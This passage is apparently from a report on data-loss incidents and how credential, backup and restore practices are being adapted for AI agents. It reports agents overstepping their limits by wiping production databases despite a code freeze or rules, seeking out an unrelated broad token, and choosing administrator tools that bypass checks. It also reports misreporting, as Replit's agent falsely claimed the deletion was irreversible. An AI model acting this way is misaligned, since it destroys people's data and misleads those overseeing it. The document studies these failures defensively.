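That is about ten times what it would be if the failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the companies with nobody in charge. At those companies, adding a sixth method would only reduce the chance of total failure from 59% to 53%, while appointing someone to look after the existing five would reduce it far more.

GitLab's list of changes fits this diagnosis. The company planned to appoint an owner for the safety of its data, monitor the backups and test their recovery automatically. By the time of the postmortem, ten days after the accident, it was taking the staging snapshots every hour instead of every day and had put the status of its exports on a public web page. It also planned to change the command prompt to show more clearly which server engineers were on, which could have shown the engineer that he was on the wrong one just before he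 acted. Most of the other items were still in progress, so the postmortem can't show how well they worked.

GitLab chose to concentrate on recovery rather than on blocking dangerous commands. It argued that a good recovery procedure protects against many more kinds of data loss than a safer delete command does. That was a sensible priority for GitLab, which had just found its backup bucket empty. It is weaker as a general rule, because even a perfect restore from an hourly snapshot can lose an hour of customers' work.

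### Atlassian's deleted sites, 2022

Atlassian, whose software helps teams plan and document their work, had working backups and still needed two weeks to recover. The company wanted to remove an old add-on from its customers' sites, which hold everything customers keep with the company (Atlassian, 2022). One team asked another to do it but supplied the identifiers of the sites instead of the add-ons. The deletion program accepted both kinds of identifier, so it deleted the sites without a warning.

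Three usual safeguards had not caught the error. Colleagues reviewed the script, but they checked which function it called and how, not the list of identifiers. The team tested the script in staging, where those identifiers didn't exist. The team also ran it on 30 production sites first, which went well because that run used a different list, made before the misunderstanding, with the right identifiers.

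On April 5, 2022, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions had gone through the normal procedure, and the company learned of the problem from a customer. Many other customers couldn't report it because the support form required the address of a working site. The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators.

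An Atlassian statement quoted by TechRadar (2022) explains that the script could either mark data for later deletion, which could be undone, or erase it permanently, as privacy rules sometimes require. The team ran it in the permanent mode by mistake.

Atlassian kept 30 days of backups that nobody could alter, and tested them continuously. It could restore one customer's site or move all its customers to a new environment, but it had no quick way to restore hundreds of customers into databases that other customers were still using. The first method took about 70 steps, partly because each restored site got a new identifier that staff had to update in many other systems. Each batch of sites took about 48 hours, and restoring all of them would have taken three weeks. After four days the engineers proposed a second method, which reused the old identifiers, had just over 30 steps and took about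 12 hours per site. The last customers got their sites back on April 18.

Atlassian's customers lost only data from the last five minutes before the deletion. The company met its recovery point objective of one hour but missed its recovery time objective. GitLab, by contrast, was back within a day but lost six hours of its users' work. Atlassian had often tested restores, but only for smaller or simpler losses than this one. It promised regular drills that restore every product for a large group of sites. In a progress report that November, Atlassian also said it had cut the number of services allowed to delete sites and was about to add a delay before deletion.

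### A blank field at Google Cloud, 2024

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. In early 2023, Google's staff set up a private cloud for it, a group of machines reserved for one customer. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the staff left one field blank in an internal tool. Without anyone knowing, the tool then set the private cloud to be deleted automatically after one year.

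UniSuper's private cloud was deleted in early May 2024. Google Cloud normally notifies customers before deleting something at their request, but UniSuper had made no request, so it got no notice. Its online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

UniSuper (2024) had duplicated its systems in two locations, but both copies belonged to the same private cloud and were deleted with it. Google Cloud's later account describes the locations as two zones of a single region, a narrower loss than UniSuper's phrase "two geographies" suggests.

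The two companies also describe the recovery differently. UniSuper credits backups with another provider. Google Cloud says that backups in its own storage service in the same region survived and were essential, along with other companies' backup software. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024), written before Google's explanation, concluded that the fund would have lost everything it held with Google without the outside backup. If Google Cloud's account is right, that conclusion was overstated. In both accounts, the useful backups were outside what Google deleted.

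UniSuper couldn't have prevented this by restricting its own employees, because its supplier made the error. A confirmation prompt at deletion wouldn't have helped either, because nobody was there to read it. The incident is the best argument for keeping at least one backup with a second provider. A supplier can also cut off access without deleting anything. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, a hosting company, which took Railway's service offline.

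### Soft delete

These accidents helped spread three precautions. Soft delete is the oldest and the quickest to use, and its waiting period can be built into a product at several levels. At Google, a user who empties the trash folder by mistake can ask support staff to recover the contents, because the application has only marked them as deleted. Below the application, the storage system can keep its own hidden copy for up to a few weeks, in case a programmer's code deletes the wrong data. Google reports that soft deletion in one of its storage systems saved other teams from serious losses several times.

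The length of the delay is a compromise. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices and says that users or staff notice most problems within 60 days. The Google Music bug went unnoticed for 30 days, so a 15-day delay would have been too short. Railway chose only 48 hours. A longer delay costs more in storage, and companies must actually erase personal data within a reasonable time after a user deletes it.

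Soft delete works only if every route to deletion goes through it. Atlassian's script could bypass it, and the expiry of UniSuper's private cloud apparently did. According to Google, its most devastating sudden deletions came from programmers working on deletion code in an application they didn't know well. It therefore recommends building the delay before permanent deletion into the storage system, where new code can't easily bypass it.

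### Backups that nobody can alter

An immutable backup is one that the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting before a set date. It is stronger than a backup behind a separate login, because a thief who steals that login can't use it to destroy the copy. Amazon has offered such a lock on S3 since 2018. In its strictest mode, even the account's root user, who could delete a file protected by MFA Delete, can't delete a locked file early. The only way to delete the file early is to close the AWS account, so the lock doesn't protect against a loss like UniSuper's.

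A locked backup can still contain bad data. If each backup is locked for 30 days and then deleted, and a fault corrupts records for six weeks before anyone notices, every remaining backup contains some of the corruption. In Google's study of its own recoveries, the hardest cases involved low-level damage that staff discovered weeks or months later. Google tries to shorten that delay with programs that check live data for contradictions. Gmail runs these checks daily, so its developers expect to learn of most such errors within 24 hours.

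### Automatic restore tests

People tend to put off restore tests because they are tedious, so Google advises companies to automate them and run them continuously. At the invented company with the 300 GB database, the nightly test could work like this:

1. At 01:00 a program starts an empty server and loads the newest backup onto it.
2. It starts the application and checks that it can log in and open an order.
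3. It checks that the newest order is from the previous evening and that the number of customers hasn't fallen sharply.
4. It records how long all this took, sends a message of success, and deletes the server.
5. If no message of success has arrived by 06:00, a separate system telephones the engineer on duty.

The last step corrects a weakness in GitLab's alerts. GitLab's export sent an e-mail when it failed, so when the e-mails got lost, a broken backup looked the same as a healthy one. If the alarm instead goes off when a success message is missing, a lost message causes a false alarm, which somebody will investigate.

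The test program needs access to a complete copy of customers' data, which makes its credential attractive to thieves. That credential should let the program read backups but not delete them, and the temporary server should be as well protected as production.

Such a test would have found GitLab's empty bucket on the first night, but it would not have helped Atlassian much, because restoring one database to an empty server is a different task from restoring 883 sites among thousands of others. A company therefore also needs occasional drills for larger losses, and these drills are hard to automate.

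### How often restores fail

No reliable figure exists for how often restores fail. A widely repeated figure, 58%, comes from a 2021 survey of more than 3,000 IT decision-makers by Veeam, which sells backup software. IDM's *58 percent of Data Backups are Failing* reports it as the share of backups that fail.

The 58% figure is probably a combination of two failure rates. A blog post by NetApp, another storage company, cites a survey in which 37% of backup jobs and 34% of restores fail. If those failures are independent, the chance that both the backup and the restore succeed is 0.63 × 0.66, or about 42%, which leaves a 58% chance that at least one fails. Both rates are managers' estimates, not counts, and a failed backup job may succeed when the software tries again an hour later.

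People have long doubted such numbers. BetaNews' *Myths and facts about backup, restore and disaster recovery* lists claims that 42%, 50% or 77% of restores from tape fail and says that people often repeat such myths to win business. In InformationWeek's *Do Most Restores Really Fail?*, a practitioner questions these "ridiculous" percentages and attributes 95% of the restore disasters he has seen to stupidity of some sort, though his figure isn't a measurement either.

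IDC (2025) reports that respondents to a February 2024 survey cited backup-related errors in about a third of the cases where they had lost data. This figure helps explain how losses happen, but it doesn't measure how often restores fail, because it leaves out the cases where the restore worked. IDC also advises caution about small samples, and the survey is named after Zerto, which sells recovery software.

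Records made by the software itself are better. In *Getting Back Up*, Amvrosiadis and Bhadkamkar (2016) analysed 775 million jobs from more than 20,000 installations of backup software over three years. They found that misconfiguration caused most job errors and that error rates stayed stable from one version of the software to the next. GitLab's version mismatch was also a misconfiguration. But a log can show only that a job ended without an error, not whether the company got a working service back from the result.

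Few companies have a reason to publish their failures, but they must have much of the missing data. In a survey reported by the Disaster Recovery Journal (2024), 39% of IT decision-makers said their organisations need to restore something from backup at least once a month.

A company can measure its own restore failure rate, but this takes many tests. If one restore in ten failed at random, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so a company with 30 straight successes can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 10%. Running 30 tests takes a month if the company tests every night, but 30 years if it tests once a year.

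## AI agents with operators' credentials, 2025–2026

By 2025, many programmers were letting AI agents type commands like the delete command that GitLab's engineer had typed himself. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor works in a loop. The language model proposes a command, the tool runs it on the programmer's computer, and the model reads the output and proposes the next one. The commands usually run under the programmer's own login, so the agent can use open sessions with a cloud provider, passwords in configuration files and access keys left over from other jobs.

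No attacker is known to have taken part in any of the following accidents.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit's agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language, and Replit also hosts the apps. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an app with a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies.

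The agent's ordinary access for building the app also reached the live data, so it didn't have to find a key. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and no software enforced it. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began giving apps separate databases for development and production and announced a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

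### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, an AWS service failed for 13 hours, mainly affecting China, after engineers used Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), which summarises that report, the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and were tracking adoption.

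Amazon disputed the report the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event entirely false. It also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

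The two accounts differ more on blame than on what happened. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. The accounts could both be true, since the agent may have chosen a drastic repair that an overly broad role allowed. The disagreement about a second outage is unresolved.

Amazon afterwards introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The review requirement resembles the approval rule that AWS adopted after its 2012 load-balancer outage. Amazon didn't say in its statement what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who reads the planned commands could object to deleting an environment, but if the reviewer only approves a login, the agent can still do anything the role permits.

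People elsewhere also reviewed agents' work inconsistently. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Of those developers, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project.

### DataTalks.Club, early 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data skills. In early 2026 he was moving another of his websites to AWS (Grigorev, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*). He had Claude Code do the work with Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from a written description.

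Terraform normally works in two steps. The "plan" command lists what Terraform would create, change or delete, and "apply" makes those changes. To make the list, Terraform compares the description of the infrastructure with its record of what it has already built. If that record is missing or out of date, Terraform may try to build a second copy of something that exists, or delete something still in use.

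Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which confused the automation about what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it erased the production system. The same Terraform configuration covered both websites, so the damage extended to the course platform, which was not part of the move. *How a Tiny Cost‑Saving Decision Wiped Out 2.5 Years of Data* (Java Tech Enthusiast) reports that Grigorev had combined the two sites to save $5 to $10 a month.

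The deletion removed two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. In a post quoted in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, Grigorev says the automated snapshots he had counted on as backups were gone too. AWS support helped him recover the data within about a day.

A readable plan works as a review only if someone reads it before the next step. Grigorev writes that he let Claude Code run both commands "Instead of going through the plan manually", in a sentence quoted in the discussion under dsr12 (2026), *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*. He accepted the blame and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, covers why access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. The accident supports this view, because deleting duplicates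 and deleting production can take the same command. A login that covered only the new website would have let the agent delete the duplicates but not production.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database on a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. The founder's account (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*) appeared on X on Saturday, April 25, 2026, and puts the deletion on the previous afternoon. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and its task was a routine one in staging. It went wrong as follows:

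1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one request, containing the token and the volume's identifier, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands.
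5. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Railway kept for the volume. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Businesses that had signed up for PocketOS in the past three months were still paying but had no account in the restored database.

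PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and Cursor's instructions also barred it from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Like Lemkin's code freeze, these rules were text for the model to follow, so Railway's API could not enforce them.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* notes that such a system generates text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it. A model asked why it broke a rule can produce a plausible answer whether or not it describes what happened. The request sent to Railway is much better evidence, and both companies published the same one.

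### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning that a token made for managing domains could delete volumes. He also claims that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". The easiest way to create a token produced the kind with the broadest access.

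*Public API*, in Railway's manual, explains that choosing "No workspace" when creating a token ties it to the whole account. A workspace is a group of projects, so someone could easily read "No workspace" as less access. Months before the accident, a user having trouble with a token wrote that he had thought the two kinds of token made on the token-creation page were "effectively the same" (jjao, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*).

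The last column of this table is inferred from what each token covers.

| Token | What it covers | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes, and this is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace | All projects in one workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project | One environment of one project | Not if that environment was staging |

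Crane was wrong that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by environment or resource, but right that they couldn't be limited by operation. In August 2026, the accepted answer to a user who wanted to give an agent read-only access was still that Railway had no read-only tokens (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*).

A project token, the narrowest kind, may not have let PocketOS manage domains. On Railway's forum, andreahlert explains in *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth* that project tokens worked only for deployment commands in Railway's command-line tool. If that restriction also ruled out managing domains, PocketOS needed a broader token, and even a workspace token could probably have deleted the database. In that case, a better-labelled menu would have helped less than Railway's reply implies, but PocketOS could still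 have kept the token off the machine where the agent worked.

### How the data came back

Railway recovered PocketOS's database, although many early reports said that PocketOS had lost three months of data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and that both companies confirmed it. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

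Crane had relied on Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restore took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact, but PocketOS waited from Friday afternoon until Sunday. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and received a short reply, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Most of the recovery time therefore seems to have been spent finding out that a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it. If PocketOS had tested a restore, it would have learned that its own copy was three months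 old, though not that Railway had a private copy.

### The same call eleven days earlier

On April 13, another Railway customer lost a production database through the same API call. antjanlaban (2026) explains in *Postgress volume lost* that two volumes were attached to one database at the same location, which stopped it from starting. Deleting one of them should have solved the problem, but the call deleted the wrong one. The post mentions no AI agent, and Railway's API would have handled the call the same way whether it came from a person, a script or an agent.

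A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation said. Customers could undo a deletion within 48 hours only if they had made it through Railway's website. Nobody in the thread offered a way to recover the data, and Railway's software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted again. It isn't clear why Railway could restore PocketOS's volume but not this one. The disaster backups may not have held a usable copy, or the support staff may not have considered using them.

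Railway therefore knew of the danger eleven days before PocketOS's accident. It fixed the problem in the week after Crane's post, which Leib says had more than 6.8 million views. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API would be soft deletes, with the same 48-hour window as on the website. It also delayed deleting the backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. It later advised customers that production automation should "almost never" use the broadest token (Railway).

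The 48-hour window would have prevented PocketOS's outage if Crane had undone the deletion at once, and it applies whether a person or an agent makes the deletion call. But it is so short that if an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

### A production database used as a scratch copy, July 2026

These accidents continued with newer models. In July 2026 a developer on Reddit described how Claude Opus 5 had wiped his website's database. Antipov (2026) retells the account in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. While reworking pages that compared software tools, the developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems with the content and the schema (the arrangement of the tables).

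The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's schema through a series of recorded changes called migrations. To compare schemas, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations. The agent ran the comparison command and gave the address of the production database as the shadow. Prisma emptied the production database and rebuilt its tables from an outdated set of migrations.

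The reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources held most of the data, but he had to rebuild the site and re-enter some of the content. The site was a personal project, so the consequences were small.

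This accident is nearly the same as the invented one in which a test script with the production password empties the live database. Asking the developer to approve the command might not have prevented it, because "migrate diff" sounds as if it only compares things, and it was the address after it that made the command dangerous. A login that could read the database but not change it would have blocked the reset, even if nobody understood Prisma.

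### Two cases from autumn 2026

In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the television competition The Challenge lost its finished season weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production company's server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*), but the programme director didn't completely rule out AI involvement (Digital Trends, *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*).

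The agent's role is therefore unproven, but nobody disputes that the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the staff could edit the season again. TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

Soon afterwards William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he returned to a message saying that it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of notes. As with agents in software operations, Claude needed to edit only a few files but was able to delete many others. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which stores copies of a user's files online.

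### Missing controls

The following table compares the accidents with the controls that might have helped. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the point.

| Accident | Narrow credential | Production kept apart from test work | Second person's approval | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Missing | Missing | Missing; the freeze was only an instruction | Rollback worked, though the agent said it wouldn't |
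| Kiro | Missing | Unclear | Missing; Amazon added it afterwards | Service back after a reported 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club | Missing | Missing; both sites shared one description | Missing; nobody read the plan first | Own snapshots lost; AWS helped to restore the data |
| PocketOS | Missing | Staging existed, but the token reached production | Missing | Own copy three months old; Railway had a newer one |
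| Claude Opus 5 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partial |
| The Challenge (agent's role disputed) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Backup failed |

The table leaves out second login factors because they would have made little difference. The agents used sessions and tokens that were already valid, so no system would have prompted them to log in again.

No agent had a narrow credential in any case where the facts are reasonably clear. This agrees with Saltzer and Schroeder's claim that least privilege limits the damage from accidents, but the table can't prove the claim because it includes only accidents that happened. Nobody writes a postmortem when a database rejects a delete command because the agent's login is read-only, so the table can't be used to estimate how often narrow credentials prevent accidents.

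### Counting the accidents

Many accidents also go unreported. One of the two Railway cases became international news, while the other got a single reply on a support forum. Herb Sutter, a well-known C++ programmer, writes that he regularly hears informal reports from different companies about agents that deleted production data or caused outages (Sutter, in *Poll*).

The largest count comes from *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort them, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 188 cases in which autonomous AI systems harmed organisations without an outside attacker, including 65 deletions of data or code. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rose steeply from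 December.

This is a vendor's claim, and there are several reasons to treat it cautiously:

- Two months later Cyera advertised a product called Agent Guardian as its answer to the problem (Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026)).
- The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the post doesn't explain the difference.
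- The examples include robotaxis that stranded passengers and a trading program that lost money, which have little to do with operators' credentials.
- The post says that PocketOS lost some data permanently, a month after both companies had announced the recovery. It also repeats the claim of two AI-related outages at Amazon without mentioning the company's denial.

The steep rise could reflect more accidents, more agents in use or more interest from journalists. Halamish and Tokarev plausibly attribute it to the spread of coding agents, but their data can't separate these explanations.

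A survey can reach companies that never publish anything. Claw Times (2026) reports that 53% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 professionals had seen AI agents exceed their intended permissions. However, a company that sells governance software for agents commissioned the survey, and "exceeding permissions" can mean anything from reading one extra file to deleting a database.

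None of these figures shows whether agents have more accidents than people, because that depends on how much work each does. For example, if agents delete the wrong data once in a million tasks and people once in 100,000, agents doing 50 million tasks a month would cause 50 accidents, and people doing a million would cause 10. The agents would have a tenth of the accident rate per task but cause five times as many accidents. These numbers are invented, and others could favour people.

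A fair comparison would also need tasks of similar difficulty, with similar permissions. Amazon is well placed to make this comparison because its engineers change production systems both with and without agents, and it reviews its operational failures internally. In its statement about Kiro, Amazon says that the same error could have happened without AI, but gives no figures on how often such errors happen without it.

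## How the practices are being rebuilt for agents, 2025–2026

While these accidents were happening, researchers and software companies began adapting the older practices to agents, with the most detailed work on credentials.

### Five places to narrow an agent's authority

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check permission each time an agent calls a tool, instead of trusting the agent for a whole session because it started with a valid credential. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to agents.

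Suppose the six-person company asks an agent to remove invented test customers from its staging database. It can limit the agent at five levels.

| Level | A possible limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent sees | It has tools to find and delete rows, but none to delete a database | One call that erases everything |
| Each call | A program checks every deletion and blocks it during a code freeze | A deletion like the one at Replit |
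| Arguments | The target must be staging, with at most 100 rows per call | The right command on the wrong target |
| Data returned | The agent gets row numbers, but no names or addresses | Customers' details leaking through the agent |
| Sub-agents | A second agent that writes the summary can only read | Deletion rights spreading to agents that don't need them |

OAuth scopes often cover only the first two levels. A token may permit deletion without limiting what is deleted or how much. Many operator accidents happen at the third level, the arguments, where a check could have rejected the volume identifier that PocketOS's agent sent to Railway.

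When one agent hands work to another, the second should have no more authority than the first. Surapani and colleagues also identify the unsolved problem of limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. An agent limited to deleting 100 rows per call can still empty a table of 50,000 rows in 500 calls.

Permissions can also add up across agents. Suppose one agent may edit the release settings but can't release software, while another releases whatever the settings specify. Neither permission looks dangerous alone, but anyone who can mislead the first agent can influence what reaches production. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can write something that another reads, and treating any two agents that can exchange messages as able to influence each other. The proposal is theoretical and has not been tried at a real company.

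### Permissions computed for each task

An agent with an employee's role holds many permissions that its current task doesn't need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that chooses permissions from the text of each task. It grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

1. The department's role includes it.
2. A classifier, a small language model trained for this purpose, predicts from the task description that the agent will need it.
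3. No rule forbids combining it with the agent's other permissions. One rule, for example, stops most departments from both reading the database and sending web requests, since together these could leak data.

The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, 500 for training the classifier and 100 for testing it. The 15 possible permissions were weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, for a total of 31 points. Noyan measured how much of that total each arrangement removed.

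| Arrangement | Weighted permissions removed | Test tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions for every task | 0% | 0% |
| Department's role | 27.9% | 2% |
| Role and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |

The rules against forbidden combinations had no further effect because the classifier never allowed one. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

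The 84.4% is inflated because it also counts the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should block fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needs, averaged over the 15 kinds) of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model tried in place of the classifier, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

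The company and its tasks were synthetic, and the classifier was tested on the same six departments it was trained on. None of the tasks was an attack, even though anyone who can alter a task description can make the classifier grant more access.

Noyan's explanation of why companies settled for roles seems right. Changing an employee's permissions for every task would take too much of other people's time, whereas an agent's task arrives as text that a program can read in a fraction of a second. But a short description doesn't always reveal what the work will require. "Fix the failing build", for example, may involve a second repository. The method also assumes that the agent can use only the credentials it was given, which isn't true on a programmer's laptop with old tokens in its files.

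Parkinson and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of the over-privileged GitHub assistant, propose letting permissions grow and shrink during a task. The agent starts with a small set and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills. Their example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which give the agent a reason to choose the weaker permission and return it early.

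The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of properties, such as handling untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and being able to send data out or change things. If the agent has one of these three properties, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and if it has two, by 3. The system never grants the third. Parkinson and colleagues present this as a design to investigate, and how well it works is not yet known.

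### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Even an agent with sensible permissions often has several ways to do a job, some more dangerous than others. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which agents choose. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offered six tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Three were ordinary, and three had broader access or bypassed safeguards. Each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second, but the powerful tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

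In one scenario, a user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent tried an ordinary enrolment tool and got an error message to retry because the service was temporarily unreachable. It switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through without the usual checks. PocketOS's agent had similarly looked for a more powerful token when it met an obstacle.

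Six of the 11 models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One such method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't very surprising, since enrolling a student is a harmless request and the model had no reason to refuse it. Instructing models to use the least powerful tool reduced over-privileged choices, but less so once the ordinary tools started failing.

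Yang and colleagues then trained three small models to prefer ordinary tools. The models learned first from examples and then from simulated tasks, where they received a reward of 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone and a penalty of 1 for using a powerful tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests.

That is a large improvement, but the practice tasks had the same pattern of errors as the test, and in both, ordinary tools always worked on the second call. The models may have partly learned that retrying works, which helps less in a real outage that lasts for hours.

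### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler approach on the same 544 scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and tested four conditions, which were the labels alone, an instruction to prefer weaker tools alone, both together, and neither.

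The table gives results for four of the eight models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of scenarios where the agent used a powerful tool too early, and the second is the percentage it completed without using one.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
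| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

Labels halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools but barely changed how often it finished without using one. When publishing an article without labels, for example, it tried one ordinary tool and then switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. The original benchmark doesn't count the run with labels as over-privileged, although repeating any of the ordinary calls would have worked. With both labels and the instruction, the agent retried the first tool and succeeded.

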